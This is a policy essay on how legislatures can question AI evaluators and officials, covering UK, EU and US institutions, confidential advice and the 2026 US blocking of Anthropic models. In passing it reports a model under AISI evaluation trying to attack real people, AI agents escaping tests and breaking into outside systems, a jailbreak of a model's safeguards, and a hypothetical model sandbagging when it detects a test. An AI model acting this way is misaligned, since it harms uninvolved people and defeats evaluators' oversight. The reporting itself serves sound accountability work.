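Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the government. According to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, it has roughly 100 staff and £360 million of public money, which makes it far larger than its American counterpart. AISI is part of a government department, so its scientists fall under the Osmotherly Rules.

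Early on, the institute's leaders answered Parliament's questions in person. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the task force that became the institute, was a witness for the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). Matt Clifford, who helped organize the government's 2023 summit on AI safety and later became the prime minister's AI adviser, explained the reasoning behind the summit to a committee, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament.

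In 2026 committees have mostly heard from ministers. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was the only witness at the February session of the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). In July he appeared with two other ministers on the last panel of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Vallance gave evidence at the March session recorded in the Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). He is now a minister and can speak for government policy in a way he could not as its scientific adviser.

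The business committee also had trouble arranging to meet the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a July request had gone unconfirmed until September, and that the institute had then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. Byrne had asked only for a meeting, not a public hearing. The National Cyber Security Centre, by comparison, took three weeks over the summer to answer a letter about advanced AI models, according to the dates on the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from the National Cyber Security Centre to the Chair* (2026).

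In October Byrne's committee publicly questioned executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon told the members that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. By contrast, an AISI scientist who had advised a minister about the model would have had to refer the members to the minister.

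The AI Security Institute does publish a fair amount. It released its findings on Anthropic's model Mythos in April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced the model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarized two years of evaluations and reported, for example, that the share of apprentice-level hacking tasks that models could complete rose from about 10% in early 2024 to 50%. The institute has also investigated a failure in its own tests. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model under evaluation in July tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test.

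It is harder to find out which models the institute has tested and when. In January 2026 Narayan told a member of Parliament that the government "does not give a running commentary" on this, for commercial and security reasons (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But the government seems willing to share such details when the news is good. In June a minister told the Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organizations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

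Byrne did get some bad news from the institute. In a September letter quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, de Zoete told him that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but that Anthropic had let no organization outside the United States test Mythos 5.1. The institute's access depends on voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, so it has a reason to be tactful about developers in public. Committees therefore have a reason to ask whether it had access to each important model and for how long, which it can answer without revealing any advice.

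On 29 November 2026 the two directors of the AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about the risks of AI systems that build their successors. The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the other committees. The directors believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter that afternoon (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*), and it did so under the title *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

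Advice to a British prime minister rarely becomes public within a day. Burnham could release it because the Rules protect ministers' control over advice, and he did so because he wanted other governments to take the warning seriously. The same control would let him withhold a letter criticizing one of his decisions. The passages he read out concerned the general direction of the technology, so they do not show how the institute advises him on a particular model.

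Jade Leung's two jobs raise that question more sharply. She is the institute's chief technology officer, and in August 2025 the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, made her his AI adviser. She was to report directly to him and to the technology secretary and split her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). It is unclear whether she has kept the advisory role under Burnham, who took office in July 2026.

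Holding two posts makes little legal difference for Leung, though it might decide whether Michael Kratsios has to appear before Congress. A committee could summon her in either role, and in both she would speak for ministers and decline to discuss her advice. But someone who helps to run the tests and also explains the results to the prime minister can easily become the only person who knows whether the explanation matched the results. A committee could ask her, as chief technology officer, which tests the institute ran and what they found, and then ask the prime minister what he understood the results to be.

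Clifford, her predecessor as adviser, has since taken a senior role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a government research funding agency. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the government in September how it had assessed the conflict of interest. A committee can still summon Clifford to discuss his time in Downing Street, though his new employer has an interest in what he says.

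### What the European Parliament can demand

The European Union's AI Office tests AI models and can penalize their developers. It is part of the European Commission, the Union's executive, and enforces the 2024 AI Act. The European Parliament supervises the Commission but has less power over individual witnesses than Congress or the British Parliament.

The EU treaties require the Commission to reply, orally or in writing, to questions from the Parliament or any of its members. The commissioner responsible usually answers, which for AI means Henna Virkkunen. The Parliament can also dismiss the whole Commission, but that is too drastic a penalty for an unhelpful answer about a model evaluation. Dismissal requires two-thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all members. The Parliament has never dismissed a Commission, although one resigned in 1999 when it expected to lose such a vote. In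 July 2025, a motion against Ursula von der Leyen's Commission failed by 175 votes to 360.

The European Parliament can set up a temporary committee of inquiry, governed by a 1995 decision, to investigate a suspected breach of Union law or bad administration. The committee asks the Commission for a witness, and the Commission chooses which official to send. The official speaks "on behalf of and as instructed by" the institution, much as under the Osmotherly Rules. The Commission can refuse on grounds of secrecy or public or national security. Witnesses take no oath and face no penalty for staying away. The Parliament proposed stronger powers more than a decade ago, but the Commission and the member states' governments, whose consent it needs, have not agreed.

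The European Parliament also has modest leverage over companies. In 2024 it withdrew the entry passes of Amazon's lobbyists after the company declined to attend hearings on working conditions. An AI company could probably tolerate the same penalty.

### Public access to the Commission's advice

Citizens can sometimes get more information from the Commission than members of the Parliament can. Regulation 1049/2001 gives anyone living in the Union the right to request the Commission's documents. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can take 15 more. If it refuses twice, the applicant can go to the Union's General Court, or to the European Ombudsman, who can inspect the documents but cannot order their release.

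The regulation treats internal advice differently before and after a decision. Before a decision, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosure would "seriously undermine" its decision-making. Afterward, the exception covers only opinions for internal use, and only if disclosure would do serious harm. In both cases, the exception does not apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Commission must also release any parts of a document not covered by an exception, so test results in a memo should be released even if the recommendation is withheld.

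In ClientEarth v Commission, decided in September 2018, the Union's highest court considered how strictly the Commission must apply this. ClientEarth, an environmental law group, had asked in 2014 for the Commission's draft studies of two possible environmental laws and the opinions of the internal board that had reviewed them. The Commission refused because it had not yet decided whether to propose the laws, and the General Court allowed it to presume that releasing any such study early would cause serious harm.

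The higher court overturned this. The Commission uses these studies to decide whether to propose a law and what to put in it, and citizens need to see them in time to influence the result. The judges therefore held that the Commission must examine each document and explain how releasing it would specifically and actually do damage. A general fear of outside pressure was not enough. This standard is more demanding than the American deliberative process privilege.

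The ClientEarth judgment would help someone seeking the Commission's studies for a revision of the AI Act, but it would be less help to someone seeking the evaluation of a particular model. The Court of Justice placed great weight on the openness of lawmaking, and it has let the Commission presume that its files on cartel, merger and state subsidy investigations are confidential. The Commission would very likely argue that the same presumption covers a file on an AI company. No court has ruled on that argument.

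The Commission must also be able to explain what happened to records it says it does not have. In May 2025 the General Court ruled against it in a case brought by *The New York Times*, which had asked for von der Leyen's text messages with the head of Pfizer about vaccine purchases. The ruling did not get the newspaper the messages, which the Commission had said it did not have. The judges found that the Commission had not credibly explained whether anyone had looked for them properly or what had happened to them.

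### The AI Office's evaluations and the scientific panel

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. AISI and its American counterpart get such access through voluntary agreements. Article 78 requires everyone who applies the act to protect the information they obtain, in particular trade secrets, source code and anything whose release would damage an investigation or national security.

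Article 78 does not override the public's right of access to documents, and the Commission would have to apply the two laws together. The design of a model's safeguards would almost certainly stay secret. The AI Office's own conclusion that a company had underestimated a risk is harder to classify as the company's secret. However, the Commission can withhold documents to protect an open investigation, and investigations often take years.

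The act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Its members may not take instructions from anyone, including the Commission. They can send the AI Office a formal alert when they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union, and can ask the office to demand information from a developer. Article 68 requires them to keep what they learn confidential. A member invited to testify before the Parliament could presumably give an independent opinion of a published model, as Richard Garwin did of the supersonic airliner, but could not disclose what a developer had handed over.

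In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organizations' systems. Virkkunen convened the panel on 9 October, and on its advice the AI Office asked both companies about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The public can therefore tell that the experts advised the Commission to question the companies, and roughly on what subjects, but not what the experts thought of the companies' conduct.

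As of 4 December 2026 the European Commission had not opened formal investigations into Anthropic or OpenAI. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that it planned to do so that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information". KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reported that each company had received two requests and that the replies had arrived on 24 November. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply to models still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that it does apply once a model gets out of the test and affects the European market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face.

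Formal proceedings could lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. They would also strengthen the Commission's case for keeping the file confidential, so members of the European Parliament would have a better chance of learning what the panel advised in October if they asked before the proceedings opened.

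## Whether the prospect of disclosure makes advice worse

Governments on both sides of the Atlantic defend confidential advice mainly by arguing that advisers who expect exposure will be less honest. The Supreme Court accepted this in *United States v. Nixon*, writing that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". It relied on "human experience" and on the example of the Constitutional Convention, which met in secret in 1787. Economists have since collected some evidence, mostly from one central bank, that only partly supports the Court.

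### The arguments for and against secrecy

The Office of Legal Counsel has taken the Court's argument further. It reasons that advisers may hold back even on matters the president could lawfully keep secret, because they cannot know in advance whether a committee will ask about the subject, or whether the president will then think a claim of privilege is worth the political damage.

Suppose an AI evaluator has spent two days testing a model and suspects, without proof, that it performs badly on purpose when it detects a test. In a private meeting she can say so and ask for another week. If a committee might publish her words, she may prefer to say that she found no clear evidence of danger, which is true and won't be held against her. She could also wait to hear her boss's view and agree with it, or mention her suspicion by phone and write nothing down. The government may then not learn of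 her suspicion when it would be most useful, and a later inquiry would find no record of it.

Nobody keeps a record of the warnings that people decided not to give. The argument that disclosure discourages candor is therefore hard to refute, and officials can use it to protect almost any document.

Louis Fisher, who advised Congress on constitutional law for four decades, documented many disputes in which presidents eventually gave way. In 1986, for example, senators considering William Rehnquist's nomination as chief justice asked for memos he had written as head of the Office of Legal Counsel. President Reagan claimed executive privilege, then let them read some of the memos once the committee had the votes for a subpoena. The office's lawyers presumably know that their memos can be disclosed, and they still write them. Occasional disclosure therefore doesn't put an end to written advice,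 though nobody can tell how much franker the memos would be without that prospect.

Josh Chafetz, a law professor at Georgetown University, is more concerned with who decides whether a witness may withhold information. He argues that each chamber of Congress should make that judgment itself. On that view, legislators would weigh the value of candid advice against their need for the information, and the official who wants to keep it secret would not make the final decision.

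Primack and von Hippel worried that when advice is secret, an official can claim expert support for a policy the experts opposed. They also described experts who were willing to be blunt in public. *Advising or Legitimizing* reports that in January 1962 the physicist Hans Bethe said he thought an effective antimissile missile was hopeless, and that a general argued the opposite a few months later. A physicist's standing among other physicists depends on being right, so publicity gave Bethe a reason to check his facts but little reason to soften his conclusion. Bethe was already eminent, however, so his example may not apply to a junior evaluator.

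Secrecy also leaves advisers exposed to their own superiors. Richard Foster's Medicare estimates were confidential, and it was his boss who threatened him.

### Andrea Prat's model

Whether exposure improves advice may depend on what the public sees. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between an expert's action, such as a recommendation, and its outcome. In its model, an expert receives private but imperfect evidence of the truth and then acts on it or ignores it. Some experts are more capable than others, but neither they nor their employer know which, and each expert cares only about looking capable.

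Suppose that 70 of every 100 AI models are safe and 30 are dangerous. Half of all evaluators are skilled and get the right result 90% of the time. The other half get it 60% of the time. One evaluator's test indicates danger, although most people expect the model to be safe.

She should report danger. Evaluators are right 75% of the time on average, so out of 100 models their tests flag 22.5 dangerous ones and 17.5 safe ones. A flagged model is therefore dangerous 56% of the time.

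Her reputation, however, depends on how likely observers think it is that she is skilled. They start at 50%, then move to 60% if they learn that she was right or 20% if they learn that she was wrong. If they see only her report, "safe" makes her look better than "danger", because they know that skilled evaluators call 66 models in 100 safe, while unskilled ones, who raise more false alarms, call only 54 safe. The table gives the average probability that observers will assign to her being skilled.

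| What observers learn | If she reports danger | If she reports safe | Better for her reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only whether she was right | 42.5% | 37.5% | Danger |
| Only what she reported | 42.5% | 55% | Safe |
| Both | 42.5% | 37.5% | Danger |

When observers see reports but never outcomes, every evaluator who cares only about reputation reports "safe". The reports are then worthless, and the government is right about 70% of models instead of 75%. Such an evaluator will report honestly only if observers learn the outcome at least five times in seven. Prat proved more generally that the more likely consequences are to become known, the more an employer can reveal about actions without encouraging conformity.

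More surprisingly, he finds that revealing actions can do harm even when the consequences always become known. This happens when able experts outperform poor ones mainly in one kind of case. In his example, the truth is equally likely to be A or B. Able experts always recognize A but can only guess when the truth is B, while poor experts always guess. Saying A is then the safe choice, because anyone who says B when the truth is A is exposed as a poor expert, while nobody's reputation changes when the truth is B. All the experts therefore say A and are right half the time. If the employer sees only whether they were right, the experts follow their own information and are right five times in eight.

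Conformity in AI testing may work against the company. If people judge evaluators by their ability to find hidden dangers, an evaluator who finds nothing may be tempted to report danger anyway.

Prat inferred that governments should not reveal an action before its consequences are visible. He noted that all of the more than 30 countries with open-government codes allowed some secrecy while a decision was pending. He also found that a promise of secrecy is hardest to keep when it is most valuable, because that is when the employer would learn the most by looking afterward. Congress is likely to be tempted to break such a promise after any disaster.

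Prat's model leaves out experts' choice of how hard to work and any intermediary between experts and their employer, and both omissions matter a good deal here. In the missile defense dispute, officials who stood between the scientists and Congress misreported the scientists' advice. The model does not include that possibility, so we cannot use it to judge whether the benefits of secrecy are worth the risk of misreporting.

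### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best real-world test comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. It has 19 seats, for seven governors in Washington and the 12 presidents of regional reserve banks, and meets about eight times a year. Staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were erased afterward. In October 1993, pressure from Representative Henry Gonzalez led most members to discover that the staff had kept typed transcripts going back to the 1970s. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the transcripts with a five-year delay, and later formally extended this policy to future meetings.

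Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), had opposed publishing records of its meetings. He told Congress that members could not debate well if their "half-thought-through" ideas would soon be public, and he feared that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" (quoted in Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017, *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*). Researchers could test his prediction because members had spoken freely before the change, believing that no outsider would ever read their words.

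Much of the disagreement does not appear in official votes. Meade (2005) recorded what members said at meetings from 1989 to 1997. Voting members disagreed aloud with the proposed interest rate 11.8% of the time and non-voting members 19.3%, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, used similar records from 72 meetings and found that members voiced less disagreement with Greenspan after the change. Their summary for VoxEU added that members had once interrupted each other and spoken spontaneously, but that prepared statements had become more common.

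The economy also changed during those years, so a simple before-and-after comparison might attribute its effects to publicity. Hansen and colleagues instead compared members with each other, reasoning that publicity should affect newcomers more than veterans because newcomers had the most reputation to gain or lose. They studied the 19 members serving at the time of the change, covering the four years on either side of it, and used software to sort what the members said into 40 topics.

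They also analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. Members prepare in advance for the first, a review of the economy, and in the second they respond to the chairman's proposal on interest rates. The table shows how much more the change affected a newcomer than a colleague with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the average before November 1993.

| What changed | Review of the economy | Debate on interest rates |
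|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Similarity to colleagues' topics | 1% to 7% lower | 5.5% higher on one measure, no clear change on two |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more, then conformed more when the committee turned to the decision. To find out which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how much the topics a member raised came up later in what other members said. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, and their influence on what Greenspan talked about at the next meeting rose by 1.6% to 12.4%, depending on the method. The researchers concluded that the gain from better preparation was at least as large as the loss from conformity. When they repeated the comparisons as if the change had happened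 in October 1990, they found almost no effect.

A newcomer can steer colleagues toward a topic, though, without leading them to the right interest rate. The evidence of conformity is also weaker than it looks, because when Hansen and colleagues applied their method to Meade and Stasavage's measure of dissent, the result was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate accuracy from 5,570 interest-rate recommendations made between 1970 and 2008. After the move to publication, governors disagreed with the chairman about 10 percentage points less often, down from 29%, and regional presidents' disagreement fell by less than half as much. Yet the researchers estimated that publication made recommendations more accurate overall, though less accurate in booms. Members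 who leaned toward high or low rates apparently toned this down to look like impartial experts. The estimate depends on a mathematical model of the committee, because nobody can directly observe which interest rate was correct.

Joseph Gardner and John Woolley studied transcripts from 1978 to 2007 and thought the committee's leadership mattered more than transparency, according to LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*. Greenspan was probably right that members would debate less freely, but nobody has shown that they made worse decisions as a result.

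### Central bankers and AI evaluators

Like central bankers, AI evaluators are specialists who care what other specialists think of them. But evaluators only advise, while central bankers vote on the decision. Evaluators also have much less job security than governors, whose full terms last 14 years, and they depend on companies that can refuse to let them test the next model. They could therefore fear publicity more than central bankers do. Publicity could also protect them, since an agency would find it awkward to fire someone whose public warning had just proved correct.

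Another difference is how soon anyone learns who was right. Five years after an interest rate decision, economists know what happened to inflation and unemployment. But if the government blocks an AI model, people may never learn whether the model was dangerous.

In the invented example, the evaluator will still report honestly even if outcomes become known only for models she called safe. If she calls a suspicious model safe, events may prove her wrong, and her expected reputation falls to 37.5%. An agency could therefore remove much of the temptation to conform by tracking what released models do and comparing this with what its evaluators wrote. This would work less well for dangers that take years to appear.

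### Oppenheimer and L'Aquila

The Federal Reserve's members risked embarrassment. Two other groups of advisers faced official punishment.

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's main advisory committee. In October 1949 the committee secretly advised against a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb. Three months later President Truman ordered work on the bomb to go ahead. In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. Most of the charges concerned his past links with communists, many of which officials had known about for years, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb.

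A three-member board heard the case in April and May 1954. It found Oppenheimer loyal but voted 2–1 against restoring his clearance, partly because it considered his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed 4–1 in June. It said it relied on his character and associations and gave no weight to his opinions about the bomb. In 2022 the Energy Department, which inherited the commission's work, vacated the decision because the process had been unfair.

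Oppenheimer's advice had been confidential, but the officials who held it against him were entitled to read it, so keeping it from Congress and the public could not have protected him from them. On 17 May 1954, less than two weeks after the hearing ended, President Eisenhower ordered Defense Department staff not to tell a Senate committee about their internal discussions, because officials needed to be "completely candid" with each other.

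The hearing also showed that closed testimony may not stay confidential. The board's chairman had told witnesses that the commission would treat the proceedings as confidential, but the commission published the transcript that June. The physicist Edward Teller, who had testified that he would feel safer with public matters in other hands, then lost many of his friends in physics.

In Italy, scientists went on trial over reassurances about the risk of an earthquake. After months of small tremors around the city of L'Aquila, the government convened experts there on 31 March 2009. Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, a theory seismologists do not accept. At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a major earthquake was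 unlikely but that nobody could rule it out. Six days later an earthquake killed 309 people.

In October 2012 a judge convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors had argued that the experts' superficial assessment and false reassurance led some victims to stay indoors. In 2014 an appeals court acquitted the scientists and gave De Bernardinis a two-year suspended sentence instead. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions in 2015.

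The verdict alarmed advisers. Many scientists abroad thought the court had punished the six for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do, though that was not quite the charge. The head of the national risk commission and several colleagues resigned in protest. In January 2013, officials in part of Tuscany urged residents to spend the night outdoors after scientists warned of possible further shocks. Thousands did, and no major earthquake came. The verdict may have made the scientists and officials more cautious, but one false alarm is not enough to prove that it did.

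Publishing Boschi's words straight away might have done more good than the trial. Residents would have learned that the scientists were less confident than De Bernardinis had suggested.

### What to disclose, and when

The Federal Reserve studies cover publication after a five-year delay, so they cannot show how members would have behaved if newspapers had printed their words the next morning, when politicians and investors could still react. The temptation to play safe would probably have been stronger. Kevin Warsh, a former Federal Reserve governor, proposed a compromise in a 2014 review for the Bank of England. According to the journalist Kathleen Hays, he recommended fuller minutes, and transcripts of only the second day of each rate-setting meeting, released after several years, which would still let members think aloud on the first day.

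Five years is too long for advice about an AI model, which may be obsolete within a year. The government could publish the test results when the model comes out, and the evaluators' written judgement some months later, once people have used the model enough to expose obvious mistakes. Britain kept its scientific advisers' minutes secret for the first months of the pandemic but later published them within weeks of each meeting, usually without naming who had argued for what, which gave individual advisers some protection.

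Closed testimony suits urgent disputes. A committee can ask evaluators in private whether an official has described their findings correctly, and the evaluators can voice tentative doubts without worrying about headlines. But they have to trust the committee not to leak their testimony and their superiors not to punish them for it.

Personal liability is the most dangerous of these tools because its effect depends heavily on what the law punishes. An evaluator who could go to prison for wrongly calling a model safe has a strong reason to call every model unsafe, or to quit. A law against knowingly misreporting test results doesn't create that incentive if prosecutors can tell a lie from a mistake.

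## Who could be made to explain the AI decisions of 2026

In June 2026 the US government blocked two AI models and asked the developer of a third to limit its release. The public has learned the reasons mostly from anonymous officials. From January, Congress's new majority can summon the people involved, and much of the evidence is held where executive privilege does not apply.

### CAISI in the spring of 2026

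In April the White House made CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, resign after four days in the job. Burns had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon because it would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a *Wall Street Journal* article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports that some officials thought the dispute had cost him the job. In May, White House officials told CAISI to take down an announcement about testing models from Google, Microsoft and xAI.

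Trump signed the executive order on voluntary model reviews on 2 June. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) reported in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the order assigned the design of the classified tests to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, in consultation with the White House and others. Some officials complained that CAISI was already doing this work.

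About a week later, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. A White House spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said the entire administration was working closely together, which did not explain the halt. Officials may have had a good reason, since a detailed assessment can show an attacker what a model is good at. But because of the halt, when the government blocked two models a few days later, nobody outside it could check what its own testers had found.

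### How the government blocked Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer networks.

On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Accounts differ on how this came about. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) cites Amazon sources who said Jassy had mentioned the jailbreak on a call about something else with White House officials, who sent him to Bessent. But a source quoted in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. If so, somebody in the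 government was looking into Fable before Jassy called.

The next day Bessent, Cairncross, chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met and asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in three calls that the problem was narrow. The government gave the company 90 minutes. Soon after 5 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before making either model available to foreigners.

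ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* described this as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice from Commerce's export bureau that restricts one company's exports without a public rule. Export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

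The Commerce Department let about 100 American companies, agencies and laboratories use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls altogether on 30 June. Lutnick warned that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if Anthropic broke its commitments.

In the same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of organizations that the White House had vetted. The company had not planned this but agreed when the White House asked, in consultation with OSTP and Cairncross's office. The administration later approved a wider release. Because OpenAI was complying with a request, there may be no letter or license file for a committee to demand. Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, would be an obvious person to ask.

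### The administration's reasons

Officials said the jailbreak gave users dangerous hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It acknowledged that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. But it said every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

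Officials also blamed Anthropic's attitude. One accused the company of "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). Another complained that it had ignored the testing regime in the June order, though officials still had weeks left to design that regime.

A different reason concerned who had received Mythos before June. Two White House officials said in *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a *Washington Post* article reprinted in *The Spokesman-Review*, that the administration had approved a list of 111 organizations and then learned that about 50 more had access. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency wanted export controls, while other officials urged caution. After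 Amazon's warning, officials decided to ask Trump to authorize the controls. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld any partner's name and said it had quickly cut off the Korean company.

A committee needs to find out which reason mattered most to officials. CAISI's testers could check whether the jailbreak was dangerous, but a safety evaluation would not normally reveal whether Anthropic had lost track of its customers. If officials were most worried about Anthropic losing track of its customers, they may have had a legitimate reason to act whatever the tests showed.

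Anthropic maintains that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). An official who was in a position to approve the release can say whether that is true. A committee should ask Anthropic which official it says gave the approval, and when.

### What CAISI's testers found

CAISI apparently tested the technology days before the government blocked it, but Transformer found little sign that this affected the decision. CAISI's head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials on the Monday after the letter.

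The only public description of CAISI's findings comes from Anthropic, which wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not say when CAISI ran the tests. If CAISI had reached that conclusion about the original safeguards by 12 June, officials blocked a model whose protections their own experts rated highly, though safeguards that are very strong overall can still have one serious gap.

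CAISI may have had more influence on the decision to lift the controls. White House officials first said Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could get around its safeguards, which security experts thought might be impossible. The officials settled for a filter that Anthropic added and CAISI tested, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. A committee could ask Lutnick who changed the standard and whether the testers had recommended the change.

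Anthropic had an obvious interest in quoting the testers favorably, and CAISI could not publish its own account. As in the missile hearings, a committee could question the experts themselves, and a tester could say what the results were and when they came in.

### Six people a committee could call

The table covers a hypothetical case in which a committee with jurisdiction subpoenas each person in early 2027 about the 12 June decision. "Yes" means that the person has no good legal argument for staying away, though the Justice Department might not prosecute someone who did.

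| Person and post in June | Reported part in the decision | Must they appear? | Likely privilege | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary | Sent the letter and joined calls with Amodei | Yes | Presidential communications for talks with Trump, deliberative process for talks inside Commerce | Strong for the first, moderate for the second |
| Chris Fall, head of CAISI | Knew the model's abilities and held technical talks | Yes | Deliberative process | Weak for test results, moderate for his advice |
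| Scott Bessent, Treasury Secretary | Took Jassy's call and led the response | Yes | Presidential communications for advice to Trump | Strong for that advice, very weak for Jassy's call |
| Sean Cairncross, National Cyber Director | Attended the meeting and joined calls with Amodei | Very probably | Presidential communications | Strong for advice to Trump, weak for orders to CAISI |
| Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff | Attended the meeting and later pressed Commerce to restore access | Disputed | Testimonial immunity, then presidential communications | Immunity weak in court but useful for delay, privilege strong |
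| David Sacks, former AI czar | Had Trump's ear and defended the decision publicly | Probably | Presidential communications | Good for advice the White House asked for, weak for anything else |

Lutnick and Bessent run departments, and even OLC accepts that Congress can call department heads to testify. Lutnick may be the less useful witness, although the letter was his. Officials told *The Washington Post* that he had been largely sidelined on Mythos until his department's powers were needed. He can still explain what information his department had when it acted and whether anyone there had read CAISI's results.

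Bessent could decline to say what he told Trump. He would have a weaker basis for withholding his conversation with Jassy, because the deliberative process privilege protects discussion inside the government, and Jassy was an outsider whose company had invested heavily in Anthropic. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court refused to treat outsiders' letters as internal advice when the writers were pursuing their own interests. Although that was a freedom of information case, its reasoning applies at least as well to a phone call from a chief executive.

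Congress created Cairncross's post in a 2021 law, and the Senate confirms whoever holds it. His position was therefore much like that of the OSTP director, and a claim that he need not appear would be hard to defend. Much of what he did was also not advice. Telling CAISI to stop publishing was an instruction to an agency, and the Espy ruling protects White House advisers' communications only when they are preparing advice for the president. Cairncross no longer runs the office, which further weakens any claim of immunity.

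Wiles has the best claim to immunity, though two trial judges have rejected that kind of claim and she too has left the post. She could probably fight a subpoena in court for most of a two-year Congress. If a judge ordered her to appear, privilege would still cover much of what she knows. A committee should call her last of the six, after the others have established who attended the meeting and what papers they had.

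Sacks had already left the czar's job by June. He wrote on X that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted "reluctantly". Fortune (2026) noted that he had often clashed with Anthropic. His post does not waive the president's privilege over private advice, but a committee can ask how he knew what he wrote. If Trump or Wiles asked for his opinion, the privilege probably covers the reply, though courts have said little about advisers who hold no White House job. The privilege would not cover what he told companies or investors.

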